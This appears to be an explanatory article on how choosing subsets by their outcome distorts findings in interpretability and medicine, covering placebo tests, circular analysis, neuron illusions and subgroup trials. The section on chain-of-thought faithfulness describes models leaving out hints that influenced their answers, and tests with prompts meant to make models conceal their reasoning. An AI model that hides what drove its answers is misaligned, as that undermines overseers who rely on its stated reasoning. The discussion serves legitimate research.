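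Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation while trying to repair the published circuit. They searched for attention heads that would make the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors without losing much agreement with the model on prompts it answered correctly. They kept 63 additions, each of which restores one head at one position in the sentence, and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

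| Circuit | Agreement on errors | Agreement on correct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Published, with a constant shift towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Published, with 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The constant shift reduced agreement on correct prompts as much as the selected heads did, but it recovered far fewer errors. The missing influence therefore varies from prompt to prompt. Adding random heads with the same structure also did worse than adding the selected heads, with error agreement between 17% and 41%.

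The repair reproduced 137 more errors, but it lost agreement on 106 prompts the model answers correctly and more than tripled the number of active head outputs. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit the team had set for the search.

Restoring the heads also showed that the object in the prompt can affect the model's answer, even though it has no bearing on the right one. One example ends with "Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is Sara. The team replaced the information that the restored heads read from the object position with information from a version of the prompt that had "snack" as the object. This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they repeated the change but held fixed the outputs of the heads that suppress the repeated name, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the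 object seems to affect how strongly the model avoids the repeated name, although the experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters. The published circuit matched nearly all of the model's correct answers without these heads, so a test on correct prompts alone would have given little reason to look for them.

### Counting only the hints that worked

Researchers also filter on behavior other than correctness. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers want to know whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a common test, which Chen and colleagues, among others, used in 2025:

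1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count the chain of thought as faithful if it mentions the hint. ("Faithful" here describes a written explanation, not a circuit.)

Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three small models with three kinds of hint. In every combination, at least 80% of the cases they kept counted as unfaithful.

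The third step makes sense, because a hint that had no influence doesn't belong in an explanation of the answer. But it also determines what the percentage means. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions with these results:

| | Mentions the hint | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the hinted answer | 20 | 80 |
| Doesn't switch | 300 | 600 |

The test gives an unfaithfulness rate of 80% because the model didn't mention the hint in 80 of the 100 cases where it switched its answer. Across all questions, however, the model mentioned the hint on 32%, and an unmentioned hint changed its answer on 8%. If a second model switched on 10 questions and mentioned the hint on two of those, its unfaithfulness rate would also be 80%, even though unmentioned hints changed a tenth as many of its answers. Summarizing either result as "the model hides hints 80% of the time" would be misleading.

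Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of the flagged explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. One of their tests makes the model unlearn a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. The test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. For one of the three models, at least half of the testable explanations contained a step that mattered. That figure covers only cases where the hint changed the answer, the explanation didn't mention the hint, and the model would have given the hinted answer without a chain of thought.

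They also sampled many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 switched answers would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% for one model. But it rises with the number of answers sampled, even if the model's behavior stays the same. If each switched answer had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 answers would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, so the result is compatible with a model that leaves out the hint 87% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or visual markers, sampling more answers made little difference.

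### Easy and demanding clues

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, raised two further problems in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). First, a switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it. In Anthropic's version of the test, the hint gives the right answer to a question the model had previously got wrong. METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time.

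Suppose that with hints the model switches to the right answer on 40 of those 52 questions, and that it would have made 16 of those switches without the hints. If it mentions the hint only in the other 24 cases, the test gives a faithfulness rate of 24 out of 40, or 60%, even though the model mentioned every hint that influenced it. According to METR, Anthropic's later work corrects for guessing among all the options, but not for guessing after ruling some of them out.

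To make lucky switches unlikely, METR used maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model got wrong in all 10 attempts. The second problem was that the original hints stated the answer outright, so the models could use them without writing out any reasoning. METR created 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, while others required doing a calculation or solving a short puzzle. METR measured how often each model could work out a clue without a chain of thought.

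In 21,272 runs with clues that a model couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps for working it out. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. METR changed both the cases it counted and the definition of success, so this result is compatible with the earlier ones. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues. They often worked through a clue without saying where it came from.

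METR also tried to avoid selecting on clue use. With ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the usual filter would have left only a few unusual runs. The model might use a difficult clue mainly when it could work it out without writing out its reasoning, which would make it look less faithful on difficult clues than it usually is. METR instead told the models in the prompt that the maths problem was unsolvable and the clue solvable, and limited the analysis to clues that the Claude models then used at least 95% of the time, or 60–70% for Qwen.

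This left much less room for selection, but it also gave the models permission to use the clue and little reason to hide it. METR acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention clues unusually often. It also tried prompts designed to make the models conceal their reasoning. These did not change the result for difficult clues, but they also told the models to use the clue, so the experiments don't show how openly a model would reason about a difficult clue it chose to use on its own.

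## Placebo tests: clean patterns where nothing was there

A placebo test measures how much a filter or a search has shaped a result, which is often hard to work out by reasoning alone. The researcher runs the whole procedure, including any selection, on something where the effect can't exist. If a clean finding appears anyway, a similar finding in a real model is weak evidence of the effect.

A clean subset is weaker evidence of a real mechanism the more often the same procedure reports clean subsets in placebo runs. Suppose the procedure reports a clean subset 90% of the time when there is a real mechanism, and the researcher initially thinks a mechanism is as likely as not. If the procedure also reports a clean subset in 60% of placebo runs, finding one raises the probability of a mechanism only from 50% to 60%. If it does so in 5% of placebo runs, the probability rises to 95%.

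The placebo has to include the selection step. When a head does nothing, keeping the best five of 15 templates still gives an average t of 2.3, and a t of 3 or higher about one time in five. A placebo run with five templates fixed in advance would give a t near zero, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that a t of 3 is impressive.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

The best-known placebo test comes from brain imaging. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in thousands of small cubes called voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They asked the salmon what emotion each person was feeling, then tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photo periods and rest.

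Sixteen voxels were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the brain cavity. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about eight. The team also required significant voxels to come in groups of at least three, but this helped little because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise. When they applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

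One scan can show that false positives happen, but it can't show how often. Bennett and colleagues' journal article on the salmon cites a simulation in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum cluster of 10 voxels produced "active" clusters in random noise almost every time. The article also reports that 347 of 490 brain-imaging studies in five journals had corrected for multiple tests, compared with nine of 42 presentations at a conference poster session.

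### Choosing and testing on the same data

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve a related problem, circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to study and to measure the effect. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated it with scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task, the participants judged whether each object was animate, and in the other, whether it was pleasant. The analysis tested whether activity in a visual area revealed the object's category and the task:

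1. Use all the scanning runs to choose voxels that respond differently to at least two conditions.
2. Calculate the average activity pattern for each condition from the odd-numbered runs.
3. For each average pattern from the even-numbered runs, guess which of two conditions it came from by comparing it with the patterns from step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 keep the training and test data apart, but step 1 has already used both. The team ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equally good results. They then repeated the analysis, selecting the voxels independently of the test data.

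| Voxel selection | Category, real scans | Task, real scans | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the test data | Over 90% | Over 90% | About the same as real scans |
| Independent of the test data | About 75% | Chance (50%) | Chance (50%) |

The placebo test showed that accuracy above 90% was not evidence for either effect. One of the effects was real, but the placebo couldn't show that, and the team found out only after correcting the analysis. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by using all the prompts to choose attention heads before splitting the prompts to train and test a probe.

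Circular selection can also create a false result inside a real subset. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, with a strict correction for multiple tests, and found the right region. But when they compared A with B in those voxels, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to pass selection if noise had raised their activity in A, so A looked stronger than B.

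*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example closer to subset analysis. Researchers record a population of neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones less so. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the manipulation did nothing. A suitable placebo test would make two recordings with no manipulation between them and split the neurons the same way.

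Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, because some claims did not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion may often have been small. Button (2019) adds in *Double dipping revisited* that separate data are not enough if researchers choose the selection rule after seeing an interesting result.

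### Explanations of random networks

The closest equivalent of the dead salmon in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has the same architecture as a trained model but has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of such networks:

- **Feature attribution** highlights the parts of an input that matter most to the output. The highlighted images can still look sensible after researchers randomize the weights.
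- **Probes** can recover information about the input from random networks with high accuracy.
- **Sparse autoencoders** find features that seem interpretable.
- **Causal methods** have found many incompatible explanations of the same small network, including random ones.

The experiment on sparse autoencoders comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to three random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so no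 word had a consistent representation.

In the main experiments, they trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and sampled 100 of its features. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge whether marks in other examples correctly showed where the feature was active. The feature received a high interpretability score if these judgments were accurate.

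In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, especially in larger models.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested a causal method on the indirect object task. They hypothesized that the model works out the name order and uses it to choose the answer. If so, replacing the model's internal record of the order with the record from a sentence with the names reversed should switch the answer to the other name. To find this record, they trained a map that transforms the activations so that a fixed set of coordinates holds the name order.

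With a flexible non-linear map, the replacement had the predicted effect 100% of the time in random networks of every size tested. These networks can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, so they are much less prone to this false positive. But they work only if the model stores the information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

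### What a random network still contains

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the input. Suppose the vector for a word is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features in z are unchanged and only their directions are new. An autoencoder trained on the output could therefore find a feature for a particular word, and a description of that feature could be accurate. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their result. They also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs, but do not settle which effect matters more.

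Another of their measurements did distinguish trained models from random ones. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite two studies, one on one-layer language models and one on chess, in which trained models did clearly better.

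A positive placebo result therefore seriously weakens the claim "this feature scores well, so the model learned it", but not the claim "this feature responds to legal terms", which could be true even in a random network.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. One version fixed the directions of the autoencoder's features at random values, another fixed the patterns that activate the features at random values, and a third allowed the directions to move only slightly. These baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behavior through the autoencoder's features.

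However, the activations came from a trained model and the rest of the autoencoder could still learn, so there was real structure to find. The directions could also move more than "slightly" suggests. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A feature within this limit could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to its starting point. The result is better evidence that the scores are insensitive than that trained features are meaningless.

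### Using the placebo as the baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives. If the alternative is a random network, the researcher runs the same method on B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

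With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with simple baselines | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Large advantage | Only the middle layers are better |
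| Where a place is | Pythia-160m | Large advantage | The final layers are better |

In the test on places, the random networks kept their trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. About 38% was still recoverable after the last random layer, so the researcher should credit the trained model's later layers only with what they add to this. The film-review result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the gap between BERT and the random networks grew in the later layers, and the test may have been too weak to confirm that gap.

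The right placebo depends on the claim.

| Placebo | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Everything the model learned | Differences between the input words |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the later layers learned | What the embeddings learned |
| A new random vector for each word occurrence | Consistent word representations | The trained layers |
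| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and labels | All structure in the activations |

To test a search through subsets of patching results, it is usually better to keep the trained model and shuffle which outcome belongs to which prompt than to use a random network. A random network gives the two names nearly equal probability, so its faithfulness scores are even more erratic than the trained model's.

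One objection to the proposal is that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many fixes so far, such as limiting the flexibility of probes, are themselves statistical. The paper exempts exploratory work from the proposal, so researchers can still search freely for subsets to suggest hypotheses.

The paper also calls beating a random network a low bar, and gives an example of a wrong explanation that faithfulness can't rule out. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, along two routes and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only one of the routes reproduces every output, so it could easily outscore a random network, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. Researchers can find the missing half by intervening on one copy. If they set the first copy to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit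 with only the second route still outputs 0.

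## What happened when subset findings were tested on new data

Retests show whether particular findings held up, which placebo tests can't do because they only check the method. The best-known retest in interpretability concerns the meaning of single neurons. Medicine has a much longer record of retests, because doctors have long wanted to know which patients a treatment helps.

### One neuron with three meanings

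Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. These inputs are a subset chosen by outcome, since they are selected for how strongly the neuron activates. The subset is also tiny, as ten sentences out of 164,246 are 0.006% of the data.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, an early language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and took the 768 activations in its last layer that represent each sentence as a whole. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten top sentences from one source at a time. These are the patterns in the examples they quote for neuron 221:

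| Source | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They start with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone with only the Quora data would have called this a neuron for songs.

To find out how common the problem was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the top sentences did have something in common. But the annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets from random directions, which mix all the neurons with random weights. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The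 patterns also depended on the source of the sentences, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. Each source occupies its own region, where sentences about similar things lie close together. Moving as far as possible in any direction therefore tends to end at a cluster of similar sentences, and the same direction ends at a different cluster in another source. Differences between annotators also contributed, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

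A few unusual sentences also appeared in many of the neurons' top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions most distant from the rest filled 48% of the places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in 56 lists. Several neurons can therefore seem to share a meaning because their lists contain the same sentences. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

The song pattern had little to do with chance, because the neuron does respond to those questions. A fresh batch of Quora questions would probably have shown the same pattern and confirmed the description. Only data from a different source could show that the description was too narrow.

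Some patterns held in all four sources. For every neuron and each of 915 common words, the team split each source's sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one source, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% showed the same trend in all four sources, compared with about 0.06% expected if the trends in different sources were unrelated, so BERT does have some general directions. But most of the trends in any one source did not extend to all the others.

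### Descriptions based on the strongest activations

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that researchers have named sparse-autoencoder features in the same way. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites earlier work that found little benefit in showing language models more than 5 to 10 top examples when they write the descriptions. But adding more top examples can't reveal what happens at lower activations.

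Such a description can fail because the feature's weaker activations are about something else. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature that activates most strongly in news texts on words such as "bombs" and "weapons". In a lower activation range, the highlighted words include "troops", "threat" and "states". The paper calls this blurring common but gives examples instead of a count.

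In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how well descriptions of neurons fit over the whole range of activations, using 100 random neurons from each of two image-recognition models. Paid raters marked which images contained the concept in a description, such as "lizard", and the team correlated these marks with the neuron's activation. Of the five methods for writing descriptions, the best had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others ranged from 0.12 to 0.16. A correlation of 0.19 means the description accounts for less than 4% of the variance in activation.

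The best method was the only one designed to fit the full range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think the two methods based on large language models did worse partly because they used only the strongest activations, which made their descriptions too specific. Scores were also low because raters were wrong about 13% of the time and a yes-or-no concept can't perfectly match an activation that varies by degree. The team expects descriptions based on top examples to work better for sparse-autoencoder features, which tend to have a single meaning.

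The researchers avoided labeling every image by showing raters mostly images that were likely to matter, such as those with strong activations, and then weighting each image to correct for how often they had picked its kind. Suppose 1% of images activate a neuron strongly, and a description fits 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. An unweighted sample with equal numbers of both would suggest a fit of 50%. With the right weights, the estimate is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 10%, or about 11%. Researchers can therefore study the strongest activations closely and still estimate how well the description fits the whole dataset.

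A description can also fail in the opposite direction, if some inputs that match it don't activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on the language model Gemma 2 2B:

1. Collect 15 texts that activate a feature, ten of them from the very top.
2. Have another language model write ten new texts like them, without giving it a description of the feature.
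3. Count how many of the new texts activate the feature.

Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

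The 6% figure also comes from a subset. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features and dropped nearly 80% because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. They warn that this filtering may favor simpler features. The test inputs also mostly resemble examples that activate the features strongly, so the test can't show what weaker activations mean.

### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

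Doctors call subset analysis "subgroup analysis", and its most famous example is deliberately absurd. The ISIS-2 trial randomly assigned 17,187 people with a suspected heart attack to a month of daily aspirin or a placebo. Aspirin clearly saved lives, with 9.4% of patients dying in the aspirin group and 11.8% in the placebo group. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains that the investigators then divided the patients by star sign and combined the signs with the least promising results, to show how unreliable subgroup results are.

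| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, while it seemed to halve the death rate for Capricorns.

An interaction test would not have shown that the subset finding was spurious. If each group was split evenly between aspirin and placebo, the two rows differ by about 2.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.01. But when an effect is the same in 12 groups of equal size, the two groups with the worst results will differ from the other ten by 2.1 standard errors on average. The observed difference is therefore close to what picking out the two worst groups would produce by chance.

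Peto argues that doctors believe many subgroup findings that are statistically no better than this one. A 1978 trial suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US drug regulator approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998. Later studies failed to reproduce the difference between the sexes, according to *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a manual for judging such claims (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020).

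### How many subgroup claims survived

Claims of subgroup effects are common in medical trials. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* cites a study of 35 trials in leading medical journals that reported subgroup analyses, and 21 of those trials claimed a subgroup effect.

A later survey covered 64 trials whose abstracts made 117 subgroup claims. A significant interaction test supported only 46 of the claims (39%). Of those 46, the investigators had planned 13 in advance and had corrected one for the number of tests. Other researchers had tried to confirm only five of the 46 with a new trial or a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. None of the five attempts found a significant subgroup difference.

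All five retested findings failed, but five is a small sample. If 45% of such findings were real and every real one passed its retest, five failures in a row would still happen one time in 20. Retests can also miss real differences because interaction tests need so much data. The survey is stronger evidence that investigators rarely support or retest their claims than that nearly all of the claims are false.

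Smaller and more recent work has found similar results. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* found 13 subgroup claims in 11 trials of drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs, and only three of the trials reported an interaction test. Five of the 11 had failed to show the main effect they were designed to detect, which is when investigators have the most reason to want a good result in a subgroup. But the investigators presented nine of the 13 claims only as possibilities.

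### The ICEMAN checklist

Because so few claims get retested, doctors need another way to judge them. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes how 15 researchers created ICEMAN, a checklist for judging claims of "effect modification", the medical term for an effect that differs between groups. The researchers collected 36 possible criteria from 150 publications, chose the most important, and revised the checklist after 17 people had tried it on published claims. The version for single trials has five questions, each with four possible answers. The table shows the two most extreme answers to each question.

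| Question | Least credible | Most credible |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Clearly post hoc, opposite to the prediction, or biologically very implausible | Correct prediction in an earlier protocol |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | It points the other way | Strong support, such as a significant difference in a related trial |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p above 0.05 | p of 0.005 or less |
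| Did they test few variables, or allow for the number? | Explicitly exploratory, or many variables (such as more than 10), with no correction | Protocol available, with at most three variables or a correction |
| If the variable is continuous, did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs? | Cutoff chosen by looking at the results | Analysis of the full range, with no cutoff |

The manual gives real examples for each question. In its example for the question about direction, a trial's investigators expected a septic shock drug to help the sickest patients most, but the drug seemed to help less sick patients more. Predicting that severity would matter without saying how is probably little better than making no prediction.

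A diet trial found that people who secreted a lot of insulin did better on a low-carbohydrate diet, while others did better on a low-fat one (p = 0.01). The finding is credible partly because an earlier trial had found a similar difference (p = 0.02).

Under the manual's third question, an effect earns no credit for being significant in one group but not in another. The fourth question is about searching through many characteristics. Investigators in a trial of surgery on the carotid artery, in the neck, tested more than 20 patient characteristics and concluded that the operation was less beneficial for people on low-dose aspirin. A later trial randomly assigned patients to low or high doses and found the opposite.

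The last question covers the search for a cutoff, which is easier to overlook. Investigators in a breast cancer trial divided patients by a measure of chromosome damage, using the cutoff that gave the largest difference between the groups. Even with that cutoff, the interaction test was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

The variable that defines the groups must normally be fixed before the treatment, or be something the treatment can't change, such as age. In a trial of intensive insulin therapy, the treatment seemed harmful in patients who left intensive care within three days and helpful in those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so patients without it had to be healthier to leave that early, and the two arms of the short-stay group were not comparable. A researcher who groups prompts by the model's confidence during a patched run makes the same mistake, because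 the patch can change that confidence.

Users then rate the claim's overall credibility, from very low (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). The weakest answers count most, so two in the worst category usually limit the claim to low credibility. A very small p-value can't make up for other weaknesses. In a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, injured patients treated within an hour had a 32% lower risk of bleeding to death, while those treated after three hours had a 44% higher risk. The interaction test gave p < 0.0001, but no earlier trial had shown a similar pattern, and the manual rates the claim as only moderately credible.

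Schandelmaier and colleagues admit that the thresholds are arbitrary. They don't know whether high ratings predict successful retests, and they doubt that medicine will ever have enough retests to find out. For now, the checklist mostly organizes expert judgment, but it can still distinguish between claims within a single trial. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, which applied ICEMAN and other checklists to a lung-disease trial, found that the investigators' own subgroup claims lacked credibility. It also found a different subgroup effect and rated it moderately credible.

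### What carries over to language models

The biggest difference between interpretability and medicine is how easy it is to retest a finding. A new trial takes years and thousands of patients, whereas a researcher can generate thousands of new IOI prompts in minutes. Leaving a subset finding untested is therefore much harder to excuse in interpretability. Unlike Schandelmaier and colleagues, interpretability researchers could also rate many claims, retest them all, and see which criteria predict success.

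Interpretability researchers can also measure effects more directly, by running the same prompt with and without a patch and comparing the results. Each ISIS-2 patient received either aspirin or a placebo, so nobody could know how much aspirin had helped that particular person. The direct comparison removes much of the noise, but it also makes a new error possible, because researchers can easily sort prompts by the size of the patching effect and choose a subset on that basis.

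Interpretability data can also be split into far more subsets than trial data. ISIS-2 divided patients by star sign, which gave 12 subsets, and ICEMAN gives more than ten as its example of a large number of tests. Splitting IOI prompts by how strongly each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads attends to each of about 14 positions gives about 2,000 possible subset rules, even with one cutoff per head and position. If none of them mattered, about 100 would still pass an interaction test at p < 0.05, and about ten would pass at ICEMAN's strictest threshold of 0.005.

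Prompts from the same template are also less independent than patients in a trial usually are. Suppose a share ρ of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between templates, and each template supplies *m* prompts. For estimating the overall mean, *n* prompts are then worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 15 templates, 20 prompts from each and ρ = 0.2, the 300 prompts are worth about 63. Generating ten times as many prompts from the same templates raises this only to about 74, and no number of prompts can raise it above 75. A test that treats all 3,000 prompts as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. New names in old templates may therefore add very little information.

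Correlated prompts are the biggest problem when the subset consists of whole templates, such as all those that mention a shop, because the comparison then depends on 15 sentences. A property that varies within every template, such as name order, is safer because each template provides its own comparison. ICEMAN's version for meta-analyses likewise rates differences within trials as more credible than differences between them.

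Peto's default advice is to use a trial's overall result as a guide to the effect in every subgroup, which makes sense if a treatment usually works in roughly the same way for everyone. This transfers less well to language models, whose behavior can differ much more sharply from one kind of input to another. Truth probes that worked on affirmative statements gave reversed answers on negated ones, and the overall average described neither group. Real differences may be more common in models, but there are also more chances to find false ones, so the share of medical claims that failed is a poor estimate of the share of interpretability claims that would fail.

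## How to check that a subset was not chosen for its result

Nobody knows what share of subset findings in interpretability is real, so a researcher has to judge each one by how it came about. The table lists seven checks, roughly from strongest to weakest. Writing down the subset rule before any outcome exists comes first because the outcomes can't influence the rule. Rerunning the search on shuffled outcomes comes last because it covers only the rules a researcher remembers trying, but it is still the best option when the researcher can't get new data.

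| Check | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A dated record of the rule, older than the outcomes | Adjusting the rule to fit the result | A trial run that nobody recorded |
| A rule that works without the outcome | Sorting prompts by noise they share with the outcome | The rule may be the best of hundreds |
| Held-out data with new templates or entities | A lucky pattern, or one tied to particular wording | Using the same held-out data repeatedly |
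| An interaction test | Mistaking a uniform effect for a specific one | A search inflates the difference |
| Results for the complement | Hiding a similar or opposite effect elsewhere | A search makes the complement look emptier |
| A sweep over the threshold | A cutoff that just avoids some bad results | Neighboring cutoffs share most of their prompts |
| The whole search, rerun on shuffled outcomes | A winner no better than chance would produce | Forgotten tries, and shared noise |

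### Fixing the rule in advance

A record is useful only if it is specific. "We will look at prompts with concrete objects" leaves open which objects count as concrete. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, including the model version, prompt wording, task choice, how refusals are handled, and the threshold for a valid response. For a patching study, the record should include the subset rule, any prompts to exclude, the source of the replacement activations, the outcome to measure, the test, and a result that would count against the claim. Committing the record to a public code repository dates it but doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment.

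To check that a rule can be applied without knowing the outcome, the researcher can ask a colleague who hasn't seen any results to use it to sort the prompts. If the colleague has to run the patched model first, the rule may share noise with the outcome.

A rule can pass this test even if the researcher used the results to write it. "Prompts that contain Mary, Sara or Tom" refers only to the text, but the researcher may have picked those three names because their prompts did well. The more arbitrary details a rule contains, the more it needs a test on new data.

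### Splitting data by template or entity

Setting aside a random half of the prompts, the usual way to get held-out data, does little when many prompts are closely related. Saynova and colleagues' 1,322 recall prompts, for example, are rewordings of 191 facts, or about seven per fact. After a random split into halves, a fact with seven wordings has a 98% chance of appearing in both, so a rule that fits a quirk of that fact in one half will also fit it in the other. It is better to keep all the wordings of a fact on the same side of the split, and likewise all the prompts that share a template or a name.

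For IOI, a researcher could look for a rule in ten templates and test it on the other five, using names that don't occur in the first ten. If the rule fails, the pattern either arose by chance or holds only for the first ten templates. Fresh prompts from those ten can help distinguish the two, because a chance pattern should disappear there too.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) used a held-out test. Claude, Anthropic's language model, compared the weights of two models, one sycophantic and one honest, and named an attention head that differed between them. The answer counted as verified only if, on 200 prompts Claude had never seen, the head's attention to the user's suggestion was at least 0.10 higher in the sycophantic model and at least twice as large. The 0.10 minimum excluded heads whose attention doubled but stayed tiny, such as from 0.01 to 0.02.

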